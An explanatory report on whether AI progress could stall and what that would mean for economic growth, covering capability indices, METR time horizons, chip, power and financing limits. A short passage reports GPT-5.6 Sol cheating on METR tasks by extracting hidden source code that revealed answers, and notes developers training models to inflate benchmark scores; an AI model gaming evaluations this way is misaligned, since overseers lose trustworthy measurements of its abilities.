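# Could AI progress stall, and what would a stall mean for economic growth compared with Europe's stagnation?

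## What would count as a stall, and how is growth measured?

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) is based on models, which are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text, images and other data. They can then answer questions, write software or carry out longer jobs on a person's instructions. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the leading models. AI companies and their investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers because they expect models to keep improving and the rest of the economy to become more productive by using them. People use "stall" to describe several ways these expectations could fail, and how much a stall would reduce economic growth depends a good deal on which one they mean.

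### What makes a model better

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. The set keeps changing, which makes a fixed definition awkward. *Our mission*, a statement by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The California law quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* instead defines it as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The department must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether that definition still fits. Only the performance definition helps in spotting a stall, since a company could use more operations than ever to train a model no better than its last.

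The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the science, lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs that improve models.

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve users. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the labs run many small training experiments and build the methods that work into one large final run. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, and performance rises fairly regularly with both, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026), the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*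 (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better algorithms as those that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its GPT-4.5, but it did better on a range of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency usually improves about threefold each year, so a result that took 90 units of compute last year takes 30 this year. Because the evidence is thin, the true figure could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold.

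Training data was once mostly text from the internet. Developers now add tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model tries many solutions, and training reinforces the correct ones. Developers used this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and first appeared in September 2024.

Epoch AI measures AI capabilities by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score in September 2026, at 166. The points have no natural unit, and only their rate of increase matters for identifying a stall.

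### Four things that can stall

"AI is stalling" can mean that the best models stop improving, that companies cut their spending on AI, that firms and workers stop adopting it, or that AI companies' share prices fall. Each can happen without the others.

A capability stall is a lasting stop or sharp slowdown in how fast the best models improve. A few quiet months between releases would not count. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described a scenario in which gains halt after 2025 and AI systems in 2030 still need people to prompt them in detail, supply context and review their work. Models have improved since 2025, so a stall that began now would leave us with better models than the scenario assumes. The OECD compares this scenario to passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500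 knots. Air travel still grew for decades afterwards.

That growth in air travel corresponds to adoption, meaning how widely and deeply firms and workers use AI. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains two futures in which AI progress slows. In one, few organizations adopt AI and the economy gains very little. In the other, many adopt it, the economy gains modestly, and a considerable number of workers are displaced. Adoption can also pause while models improve. The most advanced models kept improving between December 2025 and May 2026, but AI use among American firms with fewer than 20 employees showed no significant change, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

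A short pause in AI adoption can be mistaken for a stall. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use at large companies seemed to be slipping, from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, repeated the analysis a year later and found about 40%. Part of that increase comes from a change in the survey question. The Bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about AI in any business function. But under the new wording alone, the share rose from roughly 30% in February 2026 to 40% in October, so the 2025 dip was not the start of a decline.

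An investment downturn is a fall in spending on data centers, chips and model development, whether or not models keep improving. In a recent, milder slowdown, Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Yet the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Because the computing power of chips sold was still growing, this doesn't show how models would fare if spending shrank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that further gains would then have to come more from algorithms.

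Share prices are the most volatile of the four, and they can fall for reasons other than a change in what models can do. From October 6 to November 20, 2026, shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Nvidia had just raised its revenue outlook because of runaway demand for its chips, but investors were worried about tighter credit, a scandal around the company's chief executive and whether AI spending could last. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked an earlier drop that November to midterm voters' support for limits on data centers.

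The four are still connected. Low share prices make it harder to raise money for data centers, fewer data centers mean less compute, and less compute can slow improvement in the models. A capability stall would also matter in its own right because AI appears to be a general purpose technology, as Carollo and colleagues class it. Such a technology spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving at its core, so it can add to productivity for many years. If the core stopped improving, the spread and the further inventions could continue for a time, but they would be limited to what AI could already do.

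### How economists measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value that an economy adds in producing goods and services over a year. A bakery that buys $40 of flour and electricity and sells $100 of bread adds $60 to GDP, because the flour and electricity are already counted in the output of the mill and the power company. To compare years, statisticians value output at constant prices, which removes the effect of inflation.

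GDP can rise simply because people work more hours in total. Labor productivity excludes that effect by measuring output per hour worked. It is also the better guide to living standards, because productivity growth is typically the most important determinant of long-run income growth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025).

Output per hour can itself rise for two quite different reasons. Workers may have more equipment, or they may get more out of the equipment they have. The standard way to tell these apart goes back to the economist Robert Solow in 1957, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* sets out the version behind the official American figures. Output (Q) depends on capital (K), labor (L) and the state of technology (A):

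Q = A × f(K, L)

Growth in output is then roughly the growth in A, plus the growth in capital times capital's share of income, plus the growth in labor times labor's share. The method assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs yield twice the output, so the two shares sum to one. Subtracting the growth in hours from both sides leaves the growth-accounting identity:

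growth in output per hour = TFP growth + capital share × growth in capital per hour

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in A. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they subtract the contributions of everything they can measure from output growth. The remainder reflects new technology, but also better management, economies of scale, the movement of work to more efficient firms and any errors in the other figures.

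The American figures for 2025 make a convenient example. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output per hour in private business outside farming rose by 2.2%. Capital per hour rose by 2.3%, and since capital's share is about 0.4, that accounts for 0.9 of a percentage point. TFP accounts for another 0.8. The official calculation adds a term that the simple identity leaves out, for changes in the skills and experience of the workforce, and this contributed 0.4. (The parts sum to 2.1 because of rounding.)

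AI can affect either term of the identity. A working data center is capital, so an investment downturn would first reduce the growth of capital per hour. If an insurer's staff settle more claims per hour because they have learned to use a model well, most of that gain shows up as TFP, so a capability stall or a halt in adoption would mainly slow TFP growth. Carollo and colleagues judge that the gain so far is small in the economy as a whole. Share prices are not in the equation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves financial capital out of its measure, so a market crash could affect productivity only through how firms and households responded.

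AI researchers estimate algorithmic progress by the same kind of subtraction. The usual model, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents it, is C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, T is training compute, and A accounts for any growth in C that growth in T does not explain. The paper treats this model as mistaken because past algorithmic gains have come largely at large scales. A new method may help only once a developer has enough compute to use it. If so, freezing compute would eventually freeze the benefit from better algorithms too, and an investment downturn could cause a capability stall. The paper also considers a more hopeful reading, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because compute was growing, and might find other methods if it were not.

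### Level and growth rate

Small differences in yearly growth add up, because each year's growth builds on the last. The table shows three economies that start with the same output per hour and each grow at a steady rate.

| Growth per year | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 25 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7% | 19% | 99 |
| 1.5% | 16% | 45% | 47 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 85% | 28 |

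Output per hour in American private business outside farming grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Growth can change by more than the gap between those averages from one year to the next (it was 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025), so one good or bad year is weak evidence of the trend.

A new technology may raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose output per hour has been growing by 1.5% a year, and AI raises that to 2.5% for five years while firms adopt it, after which growth returns to 1.5%. Output per hour would then remain about 5% higher than it would have been without AI. But anyone watching only the annual figures would see growth fall by one percentage point and might conclude that the technology had failed.

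Forecasts often confuse the level of productivity with its growth rate. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, who on average expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. That is a gain in level, which would add a little under half a percentage point to yearly growth over those three years and nothing afterwards unless further gains followed. Similarly, if AI capabilities stalled, firms would keep the gains they had already made, and growth could stay high for some years while they made fuller use of existing models.

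It is easier to judge whether half a point or a full point of yearly growth is a lot by comparing it with a real economy's growth. Europe is a natural comparison because it is rich and has access to the same technology. British and German firms, for example, are part of the sample in which Yotzov and colleagues found 69% of firms using AI. Europe is also commonly said to have grown more slowly than the United States, though economists dispute by how much.

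## Is frontier AI progress slowing at present?

Frontier AI progress has not slowed, according to the measurements available in early December 2026. The best scores have risen about twice as fast since late 2024 as they did before, and the newest models are close to that faster trend. But most of these measurements cover work that a computer can check, mainly mathematics and programming. Progress is much harder to measure on work that calls for judgment, where the models still fall short of a good employee.

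### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI points out that models usually go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within one to three years, after which the test can't distinguish a good model from a better one. The ECI avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks, old and new, on one scale.

Epoch AI assumes that each model has one underlying level of ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

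expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. It can compare two models that were given different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests.

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1 per point, a model 14 points above the difficulty should score about 80%, and one 28 points above it about 94%. The second 14 points of ability add much less to the score than the first, so progress on any one benchmark appears to slow near the top even when ability rises steadily.

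Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Every new result feeds into the joint estimate, so the scores of older models can shift a little.

### The trend since September 2024

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year by fitting a straight line to 13 reasoning models, each of which set a record among reasoning models on release. A separate line through 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The table compares some of the reasoning models with their trend line.

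| Model | Released | ECI score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

The best score rose by 25.8 points in the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. These scores show no slowdown, since the rate was almost the same from o1-mini to GPT-5 (14.8 points a year) as from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (14.9). Most of the scores could be off by two or three points in either direction, so a modest change of pace might not show up.

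The summer of 2026 looked less impressive. None of the models that Epoch AI had scored by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 came closest with 161.6, when the trend line was approaching 164. There have been longer gaps between records. GPT-4's March 2023 record stood for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as the longest run at the top of the index.

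GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The trend line for September runs from about 165 to 166. This comparison slightly favors Astra, because the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also rose by about a point between the two sets of figures. Without that point, Astra would still be close to the line.

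Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the ECI. The trend line stood at about 168 in mid-November, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record-setter ran from about 164 to 174. Any score above GPT-6 Astra's is therefore consistent with the trend, but the interval is too wide to reveal a mild slowdown yet.

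A second index also shows recent gains. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and behind only Claude Fable 5.2. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. On the firm's separate index for coding agents, though, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, and Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor. This matters because AI companies have targeted programming, but one pair of releases is too little to establish a slowdown.

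### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a more concrete unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

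Researchers usually describe progress by how long the time horizon takes to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 196 days for the whole record and 131 days for the period since 2023. An older set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks affects the estimate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update, from November 2026, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

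| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, as estimated in January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward, as estimated in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These estimates fit well with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. However, both measures are biased toward programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

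METR's estimate of the doubling time is much more certain than its estimates of the time horizons. Its original analysis treated the human time for each task as exactly known, even where few people had tried the task or none had succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well.

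The measure works worst for the most capable models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A very strong model succeeds at almost all of them, so METR has few failures from which to estimate the 50% point. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a very wide interval. One or two more failures might have changed the estimate greatly.

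Cheating adds to the problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update, in which METR added much longer tasks. On the new set, GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week. The longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but the measurements are somewhat less accurate because most of the human times are estimates, as Faisal notes.

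### Testing for an acceleration

A series of rising scores can look like an acceleration by chance, especially when there are only a dozen or so points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this more carefully, using four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

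Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from the slowest, a single straight line with no acceleration, to the fastest, a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a finite date. A flexible enough curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecasts against results up to six months ahead, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

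For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upward did nearly as well on individual measures. The evidence that progress has accelerated is therefore strong, but it doesn't show whether progress is now steady at the faster pace or still speeding up.

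WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, so gains elsewhere may not have carried over. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The exact timing and cause of the change in pace are harder to establish. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for a break on any date and found one in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The frontier's yearly gain rose then from about 8 points to about 15. The same analysis dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. With scores this noisy, an estimated break could easily be some months off. Developers also changed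 several things at around the same time, including using more compute for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. Whether the faster pace is a one-time gain depends partly on which of these changes caused it.

### Reasons for caution about the scores

AI models can quickly approach the maximum score on a test, as they have on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the same tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Neither test can now measure much further progress, so an index built from benchmarks stays informative only if researchers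 keep creating harder ones.

Hard benchmarks can contain many mistakes, too. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised all models' scores but barely changed their ranking, so they affect the size of the measured gains more than which model is ahead.

Developers may also train their models specifically to do well on the tests. Epoch AI says this can make the ECI overestimate some models, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Epoch AI runs many of its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of companies publishing only their best results but can't correct for training aimed at a benchmark.

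The larger concern is that the benchmarks leave out tasks that require judgment. A computer can't check whether a research question is promising the way it can check a proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests of judgment that METR added in November. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

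Models have improved somewhat even here. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But there are too few tests of this kind to estimate a rate of progress.

Models also do much worse on real work than their headline scores suggest. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal summarizes, used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate time horizons on real tasks at an 80% success rate. The estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, whereas extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly 5 and 11 hours. Real tasks differ from test tasks in many ways, so I would not read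 much into the exact ratio, but a gap of this size would help explain why rapid gains on benchmarks need not bring equally rapid gains in output.

Small error rates also matter more in longer jobs. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. A business may then need someone to check all the work, which reduces the saving.

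Models also seem to learn poorly from their own experience. When Epoch AI tested them on a complex board game, they struggled to improve through repeated play. Most benchmarks would miss this weakness because models start fresh on each problem.

### The wall of late 2024

Many commentators had already concluded in late 2024 that AI progress had stalled. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data.

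The reports were partly right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI, below the 142.7 scored by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Non-reasoning models kept improving, but at the slower rate of 6 points a year. The mistake was to assume that the whole frontier depended on pre-training alone. Reasoning models were already out when the reports appeared, but anyone who had followed only the successors to GPT-4 would have missed them.

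Progress after that was fast but fairly even. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but they did not. Their doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025, but there was no very large jump, even though companies had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

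The mathematics results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with a stall in progress. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems before its release.

No company can train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so these results are better evidence of rapid progress than another high benchmark score. But they come from a field in which a computer can check the work, and they are weak evidence of how fast models are improving at the jobs that make up most of the economy.

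## What could make progress slow down?

AI progress depends on compute and other inputs that have been growing severalfold a year, and growth that fast can't continue for long. Compute growth will probably have to slow first. The leading companies can keep multiplying their compute for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but after that their growth will depend on how fast the industry can make more chips. A shortage of electricity, money or good training tasks could slow progress sooner, as could new laws or the end of some one-time gains.

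### Chips

A company that wants to quadruple its compute every year needs four times as many chips or much better ones, but world supply isn't growing that fast. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had only recently started shipping its new Rubin chips.

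That rate covers only new chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth is already close to that, at 2.6-fold over a recent year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

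This slowdown has barely affected the leading AI companies because they use only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025.

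If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, their share would grow by a third each year and reach roughly 80% within five years. Soon afterwards, their compute could grow no faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple their compute every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which would be feasible only if AI had already sped up economic growth dramatically.

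Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips for years, and researchers could still find better methods with the compute they had. Chips would keep improving too. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but performs about 200 times as well, according to Epoch AI.

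Chip makers may also be able to expand faster than they have so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* traces the limits on production in 2025 to memory and to advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, rather than to the processors themselves. Supply can also rise quickly when a manufacturer works hard to increase output. For example, the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

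The AI industry has enough money to build new chip factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could cover three years of capital spending by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. But a chip factory takes years to build and longer to pay off, so manufacturers will expand only if they expect demand to last.

### Electricity

A data center campus that draws 200 megawatts uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American homes, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). It runs almost constantly and needs its own substations and high-voltage lines. In a March draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh writes that permits and grid connections can take several years, which makes electricity the main constraint in many places.

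The March draft put American data center capacity at about 50 gigawatts (GW), with another 36 GW under construction. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh projected that developers would complete 183 GW by 2032. Those data centers would use roughly as much electricity as all American homes do now. Utilities may well be unable to supply that much in six years.

So far, though, electricity has not stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that some go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, about every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. These two trends imply that computing per watt improves by roughly 40% a year.

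Companies can also split a project across several sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting 1.43 GW of capacity from five sites. The sites' developers supply land, permits and access to power, so construction can proceed at all five at once. This makes a sudden halt unlikely, but good sites with spare power are scarce, and each one a company uses leaves fewer for the next project.

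### Money

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American buildout would cost an average of 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. He starts with the cost of a 200-megawatt campus:

- $2.2 billion for the data center itself
- $0.4 billion for substations and other power infrastructure
- $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment

This adds up to $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per GW. At that price, 183 GW would cost about $7.5 trillion. His full estimate is $10.3 trillion, partly because it includes spending by 2032 on another 118 GW that developers would finish later. Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63% of a GDP averaging about $35 trillion. As a share of the economy, that is more than the United States invested in its railroad, highway or telecommunications booms.

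The estimate depends heavily on how much developers build. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied a 200 GW buildout by the same cost per GW and got 2.8% of GDP. Developers may also never build some announced projects. Epoch AI found that actual investment in American computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Annual spending would have to rise well above 3.63% in the later years to average 3.63% over the whole period.

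The companies that do most of the spending can no longer pay for it all from current income. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. These companies increasingly lease data centers from separate companies, which borrow to build them.

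Borrowing makes the buildout depend on what lenders expect AI to earn. If revenue disappoints, lenders could stop financing new data centers even while models keep improving. Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to the financial system moderate but concluded that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations.

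Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI infrastructure. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

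I find this convincing for 2026 but less so for later years. Broadcom and Google, which backs the data center leases, both profit from the AI boom, so a downturn could hurt Anthropic and its guarantors at the same time. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, but lenders can't count on that happening again. The deals also came before AI share prices fell in November 2026.

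### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of how METR's time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute (C) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A):

time horizon = F(A × C)

If better algorithms let a company get the same result with a third of the compute, A has tripled. The function F converts this "effective compute" into a time horizon. Growth in the time horizon is then:

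growth in time horizon = s × (growth in C + growth in A)

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45.

The next step is to explain where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which also need compute (E). New ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve. The model represents both effects with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

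yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That growth rate can hold steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires:

growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in E

If E starts to grow more slowly, A soon slows down too. Now suppose that companies increase their training compute and experimental compute at the same rate, g. Then:

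growth in time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

If s, λ and β stay constant, halving g halves the time horizon's exponential growth rate, so the horizon takes twice as long to double. A time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14 months. Over four years, it would grow about 11-fold instead of 116-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. When the researchers plotted time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales, the results lay close to straight lines with similar slopes, but the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

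They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which grows more slowly from about 2028. A model that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years late. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If s falls as compute grows, as the flattening suggests, even a model that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

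Those dates already look too pessimistic. GPT-6 Astra can do week-long tasks on METR's new test set, and the projected slowdown hasn't started. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, so models need two more doublings to do month-long tasks. That would take about seven months at the pace METR measured in November 2026, and a little over two years if the doubling time rose to 14 months.

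The model also can't explain why time horizons have grown much faster since 2024. It assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, but compute growth at the leading companies hasn't sped up to match. Either the extra gains came from a one-time improvement in methods, or progress depends less on compute than the model assumes.

The most important assumption is that compute, not the number or skill of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a future in which AI systems do the research themselves and speed up progress without more chips. Including human researchers in the model changes the estimate only slightly. If companies kept hiring at their recent pace, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

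### Data and training tasks

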